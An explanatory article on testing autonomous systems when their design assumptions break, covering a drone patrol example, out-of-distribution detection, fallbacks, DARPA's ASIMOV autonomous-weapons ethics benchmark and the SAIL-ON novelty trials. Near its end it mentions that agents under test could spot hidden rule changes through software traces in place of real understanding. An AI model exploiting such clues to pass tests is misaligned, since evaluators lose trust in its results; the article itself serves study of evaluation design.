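# Testing whether autonomous systems still act acceptably when their initial assumptions are broken

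## Assumptions, unfamiliar situations and acceptable action

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without direct human control. Examples include self-driving cars, insulin pumps that set their own doses, and military drones that fly patrols by themselves. Designers cannot foresee everything such a system will encounter, so they build it on assumptions, such as that the road has grip, the camera works, and whoever gives the orders has the authority to give them. Ordinary tests check whether the system does its job while these assumptions hold. In some tests, however, the testers deliberately make an assumption false and observe what the system does.

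Tests that break an autonomous system's initial assumptions are useful wherever the system works near people and nobody is ready to correct it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has taken an interest in them, and they are relevant to how armed forces decide whether a weapon may go into service. A result means little unless the reader knows who chose the assumption to break, what behaviour the testers had agreed to call acceptable, and what a pass proves.

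### A patrol drone and what it takes for granted

Suppose an army sends a small drone to patrol ten kilometres of road. The drone carries a camera and a radio but no weapon. The army tells it that the road is closed to civilians and orders it to mark every vehicle it finds there as hostile on a shared map, which other units use to pick their targets.

An assumption is something that must be true for a system to behave as its designers intend, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A broken assumption is one that is false when the system acts. The drone depends on dozens of assumptions about the world, its own sensors and body, and its orders.

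The drone's designers assume that no civilians use the road. Then a bridge collapses elsewhere, and the soldiers at the checkpoint let a family's car through. The drone's sensors work and its orders have not changed, but it marks the car as hostile on its map because the designers' assumption about the world is no longer true.

The drone's designers assume that its satellite position is accurate to within a few metres. When radio interference shifts that position by 300 metres, the drone follows a parallel road that is open to everyone and reports the traffic there as traffic on the closed road.

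They assume the drone's orders still stand. Headquarters cancels the patrol at noon because a ceasefire has begun, but the drone is behind a hill and out of radio contact. The road is still closed, the position is exact and the truck really is military, but the entry on the map is wrong anyway.

The drone's software also misinterprets the phrase "closed to civilians" by treating a rule about who may use the road as a fact about who does. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a framework for robots that take instructions from people, deals with this by treating whatever an instruction presupposes as a condition to check before acting. The condition may concern physical possibility, timing or social permission, and agreeing on what the words mean does not establish that it holds.

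Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the notion of an assumption a stricter form. They study cyber-physical systems, the engineers' name for software coupled to sensors and moving parts. Let *m* be a model of the system, *x* the data and other material that went into the design, *w* the real system and *e* the environment in which it runs. Let *Ĝ* be a guarantee that holds on the model, *G* the corresponding guarantee in the real world, and *A* the assumption. Then

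$$(m,x \models \hat{G}) \wedge ((w,e,m,x) \models A) \Rightarrow (w,e \models G)$$

The formula means that if the guarantee holds for the model, and the assumption *A* holds for this model in this real setting, then the guarantee holds for the real machine. The implication runs only in that direction, so nothing follows from the formula when *A* is false. The drone might still do well, by luck or because somebody left a generous margin, but to find out, testers have to break the assumption and observe what the drone does.

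Li and colleagues also counted the assumptions that researchers wrote down in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, and found 423. Of the labels they attached to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned how the researchers had modelled the system and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although many of the safety claims depended on good sensor data. Their survey left out research on interaction with people, so it has little bearing on orders.

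### Unfamiliar inputs

Engineers call an input or situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those the developers used to train or test the system. An OOD input and a broken assumption can occur together, but each also occurs without the other.

If the army reopened the road yesterday and nobody updated the drone's map, the patrol relies on the false assumption that the road is closed. An alarm for unusual images would not detect this, because the camera records cars on tarmac in daylight, the same kind of pictures that filled the training set. Unusual images can also appear when the road really is closed. If it snows and the training pictures all come from summer, every frame is out of distribution (OOD). But if the drone steers by satellite, finds vehicles with a heat sensor and uses the camera only for the record, the snow may not break any assumption on which the design relies.

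*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a case in which an assumption failed while the data still looked normal. A Crazyflie, an open-source nano-drone, had to follow the walls of an apartment while staying at least 200 mm away, but it kept hitting them. The controller took its distance from a localisation system, which reported a plausible 210 mm when the wall was 190 mm away. The researchers observed no fault in the implementation, and the controller behaved as designed. The failed assumption was that the position estimate was accurate enough.

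Unfamiliarity is also hard to define. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has no generally agreed definition of it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show the difficulty with everyday photographs. They brightened an image classifier's test pictures in three steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the pictures become out-of-distribution. Individual errors don't mark the boundary either, because the classifier recognised one cat even at the strongest setting and mislabelled a frog in an unaltered picture.

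They propose asking whether an input lies within the model's scope, the set of inputs on which its answer is correct. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, takes up this proposal and treats out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a rough proxy for errors at best. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related problem in the same field, where an image can look valid pixel by pixel and yield a confident answer even though the network has not picked up the features its answers normally depend on.

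Many designs assume that the data in service will follow the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs break that assumption. Li and colleagues list this "no distribution shift" condition as an assumption like any other. Designs can rely on many other assumptions, and a test that only presents unusual images leaves those untested. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme used "novelty" for a change that violates an explicit or implicit assumption of an agent (the program under test).

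Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that detecting an out-of-distribution input reveals little about how the system will then perform.

### Acceptable action

An action is acceptable if it stays within the limits set by safety, law and orders. The system may act acceptably by stopping, asking a human or giving up the task. When the drone encounters the family's car, at least four things can happen.

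| What the drone does | Patrol finished? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs the car as probably civilian, does not mark it as hostile, flies on | Yes | Yes |
| Breaks off and flies home | No | Usually, if the way home is safe and no unit depends on the patrol |
| Circles and sends the picture to an operator with a query | Late, or in part | Yes, if somebody answers in time |
| Marks the car as hostile and flies on | Yes | No |

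Scoring these outcomes by finished patrols gives the top and bottom rows full marks, while the two cautious rows lose points. A test that measures only task performance therefore gives the best and worst outcomes the same score, and it ranks a patrol that may get a family killed above one that turned back.

In the top row, the order covered every vehicle, but the drone left one out. Somebody has to decide beforehand that law and safety override the letter of the order here, and that is more than an engineering decision. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed method from the University of York for arguing that such a system is safe. It assumes that an accepted definition of "sufficiently safe" exists and leaves legal and ethical questions to separate guidance.

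The size of an error is also a poor guide to acceptability. Sinha and colleagues imagine a delivery drone whose vision network misses a type of object that was absent from its training. Missing a distant bird is unlikely to lead to a collision, but the same kind of error with a nearby tree can bring the drone down.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping can itself create a hazard, so a test should not count it as a pass in every case. Hawkins and colleagues work through a robot that meets an object on its planned path and can carry on, slow down, go round or stop and wait. For each choice, they compare what is really there with what the robot's software has registered. Carrying on ends in a collision, and slowing down in a milder one. Going round is safe. They list stopping and waiting as a "possible obstruction hazard", whether or not the robot has detected the object. In another of their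 examples, a self-driving car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who does not exist, and the car behind may run into it.

A drone in the air has no neutral choice, since even hovering drains its battery. Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot must always choose some action, even when its own checks have flagged its perception as unreliable, and that a drone making an emergency landing must not come down on a busy road. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that severe weather has blown out to sea and out of contact with its base, where landing may mean landing on water.

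Designers therefore prepare a fallback, a simpler action for the system to take when its normal behaviour cannot be relied on. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "minimum risk strategy" for the fallback of a system that has left the conditions its designers planned for. A run-time monitor is software that checks during operation whether an assumption still holds. It can trigger the fallback if its designers have defined a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline and somebody responsible, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends.

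A fallback also depends on assumptions. If the patrol drone's fallback is to fly home by satellite navigation, interference that shifts its satellite position will also make the fallback fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines under AI control, warns that one failure in shared sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the check on an action and the fallback behind it. Even when a fallback reaches a safe state, it does not complete the task.

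Handing over to a human has a similar weakness. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over from the automation. People are bad at watching a machine for hours, they lose skills they rarely use, and they sometimes override a system that was behaving safely. Lohn adds that safe modes and handovers help less as automation rises, because fewer systems will have a human available to take control. A query from the patrol drone is useful only if the operator answers while the car is still in view.

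### The five steps of a test

1. List the assumptions. The written requirements supply the easy ones. Di Placido and colleagues separate these from implicit assumptions, which sit undocumented in the code or the model and which software still has trouble extracting. Detail matters here. An office robot's designers may list "walls" as part of its surroundings, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that some sensors, laser scanners among them, cannot detect a translucent one, so the list has to include the material.

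2. Choose one to break. Starting with one at a time makes sense, because a crash alone does not show which assumption gave way. Late detection of the wall, a poor position estimate or a failed avoidance manoeuvre could each have explained the Crazyflie's collisions, and the researchers used the flight records to settle it. The choice should not rest with the developer alone, who will tend to pick a break already foreseen. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a federally funded research centre, advised Pentagon evaluators to work independently of developers and to draw on expert knowledge and intelligence reports for realistic conditions outside the design, such as a new sensor or a new threat.

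3. Hide the break or announce it. If the testers reopen the road without updating the drone, they test whether it registers the change and also what it does then. If they send it a message that the road is open, they test only the response. Running both helps to locate a failure. They also have to settle from whom they hide it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory no longer counts data as unseen once the developer has had it, and a drone operator who knows that a civilian car is coming will answer the query faster than any operator would in the field.

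4. Define the acceptable outcomes beforehand. Hawkins and colleagues require a test plan to state the required result for each test case. For the family's car it might read: the drone must not mark the car as hostile; it may turn back; if it sends a query, it must do so within twenty seconds. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, writing about the accuracy of models, allows a more lenient requirement on data far from what the designers assumed. That is reasonable for finishing the patrol. It is much harder to defend for marking civilians as targets. And if the testers wait until they have watched the flight, almost anything short of a crash can pass for caution.

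5. Compare with an unbroken baseline, meaning the same test with the assumption true. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends plotting performance against the distance between the original data and the altered data, with the original at zero. The baseline matters even more for conduct than for accuracy. Imagine that the patrol drone turns back on eight flights out of ten when the testers put a civilian car on the road. That looks careful, until they run ten flights with only military trucks there and it turns back on eight of those too.

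## DARPA's ASIMOV programme and the instruction to test broken assumptions

In January 2024 DARPA invited companies and universities to bid for work on the ethics of autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. DARPA wanted a benchmark, a standard set of tests with a scoring method, to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well a system behaves in it. The bidders were not to build weapons or the software that controls them. DARPA named the programme Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV, after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer who published three laws for robots in 1942. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark for robot safety, which *ARC* (2026) describes, is unrelated.

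The New Republic covered the programme in the winter of 2024–25. It reported that agency employees have an explicit instruction to "gauge the system's ability to execute its tasks when initial assumptions are broken". The same sentence also covers assumptions "found to be in error".

### Where the instruction comes from

The article does not name the document it is quoting. The instruction does not appear in the main text of DARPA's call for bids, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), which the article quotes elsewhere. That call also addresses outside bidders, not agency employees.

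The instruction to test broken assumptions may come from an appendix. DARPA asks bidders to consider ethical concerns beyond the Pentagon's own principles, such as the fairness of training data and the law on when and how to fight wars, and refers them to "Appendix 4" for more. The instruction would fit well in such a list. However, the solicitation contains no Appendix 4, and its seven attachments are lettered A to G. Six are templates and instructions for submitting a bid, and the seventh is a guide to handling sensitive but unclassified information. The appendix could be inside one of them, or DARPA could have added it later. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA updates ASIMOV program* reports that the agency updated the notice on 9 February 2024.

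So it is unconfirmed which document contains the sentence and whom DARPA wrote it for. The New Republic is the only known source for the wording. If the sentence comes from the appendix, it is one of several considerations for people designing a benchmark, and The New Republic got the audience wrong. If it comes from an internal document, DARPA's staff may have to apply it themselves, which is possible because DARPA is on the government team that checks the contractors' work.

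### What "execute its tasks" leaves out

The instruction seems to cover two situations. An assumption breaks when it is true at launch but stops being true during the mission, for example because a ceasefire begins. An assumption "found to be in error" may have been false from the start, for example because a map was already out of date at take-off. The wording doesn't specify who finds the error, so testers could follow the instruction by either announcing the break or hiding it.

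The words "execute its tasks" cause more trouble. A delivery robot that takes the ramp when the lift is out of order does well to finish its task, but a weapon's task may be an attack. Suppose an army sends an armed drone to destroy a rocket launcher in a farmyard that its planners believe is empty of civilians, and the testers put a refugee family in the yard. As with the patrol drone, scoring finished tasks rewards the wrong conduct, because a drone that fires beats one that holds its fire. Scoring acceptable action would probably reverse the ranking, though not certainly, because the law of armed conflict does not forbid every attack that endangers civilians.

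On a more charitable reading, a military task includes the limits on how a soldier may carry it out, so holding fire could count as doing the task properly. The solicitation gives this some support. In it, DARPA lists things a benchmark might observe while a weapon decides whether to attack, including the rules of engagement (a commander's rules on when to use force), the no-strike list, the proportionality of the force, and the weapon's ability to disengage or switch to another target.

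DARPA also calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" of the programme. The intent is what the commander wants the ordered steps to achieve, and soldiers rely on it when a plan no longer fits the facts. If the commander in the example wants the rocket fire to stop, the drone might wait until the launcher leaves the yard. But a tester with only the quoted sentence to go by would have no reason to score the wait as a success.

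A weapon that has to detect false assumptions on its own also needs a way to represent doubt. Peggy Wu, a research scientist at the weapons manufacturer RTX, told The New Republic that a first step would be a system that recognises it could have acted differently. She treats doubt as something like probability, and warned that the computation required grows explosively. Twenty assumptions that may each be true or false already give 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, just over a million. A practical system will have to leave most combinations unexamined, so somebody has to choose which assumptions it may doubt.

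### From five principles to a simulated scene

ASIMOV takes its ethics from the Pentagon's five principles for artificial intelligence, under which a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The contractors break each principle down into something a tester can check. In DARPA's example, "responsible" is first narrowed to exercising care, and then to whether the operators and the system took due care in the given situation. Two of the five examples concern only the developers, asking whether they took deliberate steps against bias and whether they used methods that others can audit. These questions cannot be answered by running a simulation, so someone has to read the developers' records.

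DARPA hopes for Autonomy Readiness Levels similar to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s for judging how close a technology is to use. A system might reach level 5 on "responsible" and level 8 on "equitable", so its score is a list of levels, although contractors may also propose how to weight the underlying measurements.

The solicitation borrows three terms from software architecture and explains them by comparison with the US electrical code.

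| Term | Meaning in ASIMOV | In the electrical comparison | In the farmyard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The benchmark for one class of systems, here autonomous weapons | The parts of the code that apply to a factory | The checks and scoring rules for weapons |
| Instance | One scenario to measure against the Reference | Particular safety aspects of that factory | The launcher, the yard and the family |
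| Approach | One concrete solution, here an algorithm under test | The procedures that deal with those aspects | The drone's targeting software |

A contractor first writes a Reference. It then uses a commercial physics engine to build a simulator that generates scenes as a camera, infrared sensor, laser scanner or radar would register them. The contractor runs existing algorithms in these scenes. DARPA does not fund new ones, and it requires open-source or other "white box" software, whose inner workings the testers can inspect. The Reference rates both the difficulty of the scene and the conduct of the algorithm.

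To judge that conduct, the contractor needs what DARPA calls test ports, which let a tester read information inside the algorithm as well as its final decision. Suppose the drone in the farmyard holds its fire, which looks like a pass. A test port might show that the software recognised the family and applied the rule on civilians, or that it mistook the launcher for a tractor. In the second case, the drone spared the family by accident and would also have spared the launcher if no civilians had been there.

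DARPA suggests that testers may one day count ethical errors the way engineers count a classifier's errors, in a table of true and false positives and negatives, but it does not define the four cells. If a positive is an attack, a false positive would be an attack that should not have happened, and a false negative would be a permissible attack that the weapon did not carry out. A commander regards both as failures. Somebody has to make an ethical judgement about how many withheld attacks outweigh one wrongful attack before testers can use the table to grade a weapon.

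DARPA also wants to score a weapon's ethical performance separately from its technical performance. It acknowledges that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce real sensor data, but considers this acceptable because it is studying how a weapon reasons, not how well it recognises objects. That separation is hard to maintain when assumptions fail. The Crazyflie nano-drone kept hitting walls because its position estimate was wrong, even though its controller worked as designed. Similarly, an armed drone that mistakes a family for a rocket crew may reason correctly from that mistake. DARPA does cover sensing to some extent. It lists the accuracy of target identification among the possible observations, and in the second phase its government team is to collect field data to calibrate the simulators.

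### Raising the difficulty

In the first phase, contractors repeat their scenes with more forces involved, less communications bandwidth, changed rules of engagement and an enemy that uses deception. The second phase may add attacks close to non-combatants, orders that pose dilemmas under the law of war, and decisions that must conform to DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It may also add perfidy, which means feigning a protected status, such as that of a surrendering soldier, to gain an enemy's trust and attack.

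DARPA describes these as steps in ethical difficulty, not as broken assumptions, but several of them do break an assumption. Losing bandwidth breaks the assumption that the weapon can reach its operator. Changed rules of engagement break the assumption that its orders still apply, and deception breaks the assumption that things are what they appear to be. Adding more forces may just give the software more to do without breaking any assumption.

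Perfidy is the hardest of these to test fairly. An enemy can easily exploit a weapon that holds fire at every white flag, but a weapon trained to discount white flags may kill people who really are surrendering, which the law of war forbids. A scene with a false surrender therefore needs a matching scene in which the surrender is genuine and everything the weapon can observe up to that moment is the same. If the weapon attacks in both scenes, it is discounting white flags without telling real surrenders from false ones. If the available evidence cannot distinguish the two scenes, attacking in the false-surrender scene is not a success.

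The contractor selects its own baseline scenes, so it is the first to choose which assumptions to break. The government team, drawn from DARPA, Pentagon testers and the armed services, may add more scenes and makes the final evaluation. A separate group advises on ethical, legal and societal questions and reviews how the algorithms behave "from a human vantage point". A panel of outside technical people receives interim versions of the benchmark at least twice a year.

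This arrangement partly follows MIT Lincoln Laboratory's advice to keep evaluators independent of developers. But the solicitation does not require the government team to supply its own scenes, and a contractor that writes both the scoring rules and the first scenes can easily choose scenes that its rules can handle.

### What the three metrics measure

DARPA set three metrics for the programme and illustrated each with a small calculation.

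| Metric | DARPA's example | Result | Phase I target | Phase II target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The Reference can measure 800 of 1,000 Instances | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | 30 of 50 similar Instances receive the same score | 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | 40 inputs do the work of 100 | 2.5 | None | To be decided |

The Coverage example just meets the first target, but to meet the second, the Reference would have to measure 950 of the 1,000 Instances. The Repeatability example falls short of both targets. It would need 34 matching scores out of 50 to meet the first and 48 to meet the second. DARPA left the Compactness target open, to be settled with the contractors and the Pentagon's testers.

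All three numbers measure the quality of the benchmark, not the behaviour of the systems tested on it. Suppose a weapon fires on civilians in every one of 1,000 scenes. If the Reference records this correctly in 950 of them and gives consistent scores in 48 of 50 slightly altered scenes, it meets the second-phase targets for Coverage and Repeatability. A contractor could therefore truthfully report at least 95% on both metrics even if no algorithm had behaved acceptably.

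The weapon would have to be graded using the readiness levels, but the solicitation sets no level at which a weapon is fit for use. Contractors are to propose the levels, with initial thresholds for the lower levels at the end of Phase I and for the higher levels a year later.

DARPA also defines Repeatability inconsistently. In its table of metrics, it counts how often the benchmark returns the correct level, but in the worked example it counts how often the benchmark returns the same score. Under the second definition, a Reference that gave every weapon level 3 would reach 100% even if it were wrong every time. The first definition requires somebody to know the correct ethical level beforehand, which is what the programme is trying to find a way to measure.

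High repeatability can work against a test of broken assumptions. DARPA's examples of minor variations are technical, such as a missing test port or a scene rendered for radar instead of infrared, and a stable score is reasonable in those cases. Adding one line to a no-strike list is also a minor change to the data, but it can turn a permissible attack into a forbidden one. An algorithm that ignores the new line should then score worse than before. If contractors counted such a change as a minor variation, a benchmark would come closer to the repeatability target by failing to register it.

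The shortened Reference can also cover fewer scenes, because it needs to keep only 90% of the Coverage achieved in Phase I. If that was the required 80%, the short version can cover as little as 72%, or 720 of 1,000 scenes, while the full Reference has to cover 950. (In the worked example DARPA writes "90% Coverage", which would be much stricter than its definition.) Testers with little time will prefer the short version, and the definition does not require it to include the rare scenes in which an assumption fails.

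### Contractors, money and results

In December 2024 DARPA (2024) named the seven organisations with contracts: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Each explores a different approach.

CoVar, which develops artificial intelligence for the Pentagon, is building a test system named GEARS. *DARPA's ASIMOV seeks to develop Ethical Standards for Autonomous Systems* (Oxford, 2025), drawing on a company release, reports that CoVar speaks of a "mathematics of ethics", in which graphs of linked facts represent a scenario and the commander's intent. The Australian university is working with Arizona State University on a project titled "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical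 readiness* (2025).

Duality AI (2025) announced that it had joined both the CoVar and Kitware teams. The company makes Falcon, a platform for simulating real places and machines. Sharing a supplier saves effort, but if both teams rely on Falcon for their scenes, an error in how it renders smoke or crowds could affect both benchmarks. Agreement between their scores would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

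The New Republic reports a budget of $27 million, with $5 million in DARPA's 2024 request and $22 million to follow in 2025. It also reports, citing several sources, that DARPA split the money into small, partial awards. *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that CoVar's contract alone was worth $8 million. That is nearly a third of the total for one of seven contractors, so either the awards were very unequal or the $8 million includes money that depends on a second phase.

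The Air Force Research Laboratory announced CoVar's contract in October 2024. The programme has two one-year phases, and DARPA can choose whether to buy the second. On that schedule, the first phase would have ended around October 2025, and the second would be ending about now, in October 2026. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, still described the benchmarks as future work in January 2026 and gave no scores or change of status. It is unconfirmed whether DARPA took up the second phase, whether any contractor met the targets, or whether the programme is still running.

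The paper *REBAR* (2026), short for "Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness", may be a product of the programme. It acknowledges DARPA funding, and its title shares several key words with the solicitation. However, the acknowledgement names the agency but not the programme, so the connection is only a good guess.

The lack of published scores is poor evidence of failure, because outsiders cannot tell whether a benchmark failed or DARPA decided to withhold it. In its December announcement, DARPA promised that the work would be public and said it intended to make the eventual tools open to the world. In the solicitation eleven months earlier, it had expected contractors to need its permission before publishing anything, because the research was likely to disclose how military systems perform. Both statements can be true if DARPA reviews results before release.

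### The dispute over measuring ethics

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". He argued that a computer can practise a task billions of times, whereas people develop moral character over a lifetime, by sometimes making bad decisions and learning from them.

This is a strong objection to the idea of a weapon with a conscience, but ASIMOV has a narrower aim. DARPA confined the work to military doctrine, the law of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards that people can list. Testers can check whether a drone attacked a building on its no-strike list without any theory of moral character. Asaro's point has more force for harder judgements such as proportionality, which weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage. The two have no common unit.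 A contractor can assign numbers to both and calculate an answer, but choosing those numbers already involves making the judgement that the benchmark is supposed to test.

T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme, concedes most of this. "Ethics are hard. Quantifying ethics is even harder," he said in DARPA's announcement, admitting that nobody yet knows whether the attempt can succeed. He argues that the stakes are too high not to try, and that even a partial result would help the field agree on benchmarks and on what to ask next.

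Rebecca Crootof, a professor at the University of Richmond and a visiting scholar at DARPA, gave The New Republic a more precise defence. She thinks it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics, but she does not claim that DARPA believes it can.

Crootof's argument is persuasive only if the programme could produce a negative answer, and the three metrics are unlikely to produce one. A contractor could score high on Coverage and Repeatability with a benchmark that consistently measures something irrelevant, such as how closely an algorithm follows a checklist. A negative answer would more probably come from the ethics advisers, if they reviewed the same runs and kept disagreeing with the scores or with one another. DARPA asked them to review those runs but set no target for their agreement, so a contractor can meet every numerical target in the solicitation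 without answering Crootof's question.

The small awards are weak evidence for the magazine's inference that DARPA's leaders may themselves think the research is a dead end. Before anyone had submitted a bid, the solicitation announced multiple awards and a plan to narrow the field after the first phase.

The other objection is that a weapons maker is doing the work. A philosopher from a rejected team compared the award to a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion, because DARPA had paid Raytheon, now a subsidiary of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons that Raytheon will make. When the magazine asked Asaro whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied, "I mean, they do anyway."

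Neither Klausutis nor Crootof answers this directly in the published remarks. DARPA's answer is to use government evaluators, outside advisers and inspectable software. These safeguards help prevent false scores, but they do less to stop a company that helps write a test from learning years before its rivals how to score well on it. They also cannot ensure that a future weapon will have usable test ports. The solicitation requires open algorithms only for the trials, and DARPA notes that future systems may have to be at least partly inspectable for the method to work on them. Manufacturers with trade secrets have a reason to resist such inspection.

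One applicant defended the enterprise, telling the magazine that a machine could in theory follow the law of armed conflict far more strictly than people do. Finding out would require a benchmark. But strict obedience protects civilians only if the machine receives correct facts. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia who also applied for a contract, worries about those facts. He is baffled that nobody pays attention to the data that armies use as evidence, and he expects soldiers to say that they killed a man because the computer told them to. Soldiers have only the system's report to go on, whereas someone testing the system in a simulated farmyard knows who is there.

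The Pentagon can also change the principles behind a score. The AI developer Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) traces the conflict to different definitions of "responsible AI". Human Rights Watch, which is campaigning for a treaty against such weapons, adds that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently removed a requirement for human judgement over the use of force. If the department loosens its rules, contractors who follow them will have to redefine a correct score, and a weapon that used to fail could pass with no change to its software.

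## A DARPA programme that changed the rules without telling the agents

Under ASIMOV, a contractor picks the first scenes for its own benchmark. In an earlier DARPA programme, one set of teams built the programs under test, while another devised changes and kept them secret. The call for bids, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines "novelty" as a violated assumption about agents, their environment or their interactions. Agents include the opponents that a program meets.

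DARPA wanted AI that would act "appropriately and effectively" in novel situations, because it expected military operations to involve many of them. The programme ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, count ten teams that built agents and six that built tests. Many of the tests were games, such as Monopoly, Angry Birds and Minecraft. Games are convenient because a tester can change one rule and leave the others alone.

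### The eight levels of novelty

A working group within the programme sorted the possible changes into eight levels, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applies a nearly identical list to a simulated mission, Scenario Zero. In it, a program flies a fighter jet that must destroy an enemy ammunition store while evading two surface-to-air missile launchers.

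| Level | What changes | In chess | In Scenario Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things with no will of their own | The board gains columns | An embassy or civilian town stands nearby |
| Agents | The other actors | The opponent plays a new opening | A launcher's missiles fly farther |
| Actions | How those actors behave | The opponent takes longer over each move | A launcher starts to move around |
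| Relations | Fixed relations between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | A launcher stands closer to buildings that nobody may hit |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece costs the agent one of its own | A damaged sensor sends false data |
| Environment (earlier "rules") | Conditions that affect everyone | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | Nobody may fire in certain zones |
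| Goals | What the other actors want | Winning requires capturing one piece of each type | The launchers hunt the jet instead of guarding the store |
| Events | Happenings that no actor directly caused | Captured pieces return after a delay | An enemy fighter appears in mid-mission |

A higher level does not mean a harder test, and the levels overlap. For example, Chadwick and colleagues classify a target becoming harder to destroy under "interactions", while Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues classify it under "relations" in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*.

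The list has no level for a change in the agent's own orders. Chadwick and colleagues deliberately exclude such changes because giving the agent a new goal would defeat the point of the experiment. The patrol drone whose headquarters cancels the patrol while it is out of radio contact therefore fits none of the levels, although the no-fire zones come close. The chess example for goals is confusing because, if the new way of winning applies to both players, the agent's own goal has changed too.

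Some changes violate an assumption without making any difference. If an agent's model gives enemy missiles a range of 50 km and one flies 51 km, the model is wrong, but the jet may never come near enough for it to matter. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), who built the programme's Monopoly simulator, give two examples from the game in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. A player must own every property of one colour before building on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are both blue. If the testers turn Boardwalk alone lime-green, its owner can build there at once, and a good player would rush to buy it. If they turn both lime-green, a player still needs both before building, so only the board's appearance changes.

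*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) goes further and treats novelty as relative to the agent. Mirroring a room's layout breaks an assumption for a robot that has memorised it, but perhaps not for one that steers by laser scanner. To compare two agents fairly, testers therefore have to know both what they changed and what each agent assumes.

### One trial, game by game

Kejriwal and Thomas describe a trial as a tournament of, say, 40 games of Monopoly. The agent plays against three pre-programmed opponents that do not adapt. Suppose the testers add a third die. The first nine games follow the ordinary rules, then the testers introduce the die at the start of game 10 without telling the agent and keep it through game 40. The agent has to signal once it is confident that something has changed, and it has to keep winning.

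The third die changes the value of the properties. Boardwalk is two squares beyond Park Place, so a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on it with two dice and no chance with three. Neighbouring properties of one colour therefore bring in less rent, while owning all four railroads remains profitable, and an agent that understood this would change which properties it buys. Any program that reads the dice can count a third one, but a loaded die is much harder to detect because the agent has to watch many throws before it can tell bias from luck.

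After the last game the testers reset the agent, so it carries nothing it learned into the next trial. They repeat the trial many times and vary the game in which the change arrives. For comparison, they put a conventional agent, which Holder and colleagues call the baseline agent, through the same kind of sequence. This agent has no mechanism for detecting or adapting to change.

Keeping the change in place gives the agent time to learn, which makes recovery measurable but also makes the test lenient. In the 40-game example, the agent can lose several games while it works out what has happened and still finish with a good score. A patrol drone that marks a family's car as hostile may not get the chance to learn from later patrols.

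### Why the developers did not see the changes

DARPA believed earlier research had a basic flaw because the people who built a solution had also invented the novelty they tested it on. The programme therefore put what Holder and colleagues call a firewall between the evaluators and the agent designers. It also required each agent to work in several domains, so that a team could not tune its agent to one game.

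The secrecy affected how teams designed their agents. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues tested OTACON, a system that works out what a home's inhabitant is doing from motion and door sensors. Its developers prepared it for activities it had never seen, not knowing that the evaluators had no recordings of new activities and never included any. If they had known which changes the test would include, they could have left that part out without doing worse.

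The developers did not know what would change, but they knew that each trial would contain one change, which would come suddenly and stay. Kejriwal and Thomas published a generator with example novelties and occasionally released a few of the secret ones after an evaluation. They drew the rest from a library of about 45 to 50, although DARPA had said it preferred unpredictable generators to large sets of prepared situations. The hidden changes were also limited to those the evaluators had thought of.

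A new rule can leave traces in the software, such as an extra field in a data file, and an agent could use them to detect the change without understanding the game. Kejriwal and Thomas also relied on teams to act in good faith and not exploit such clues.

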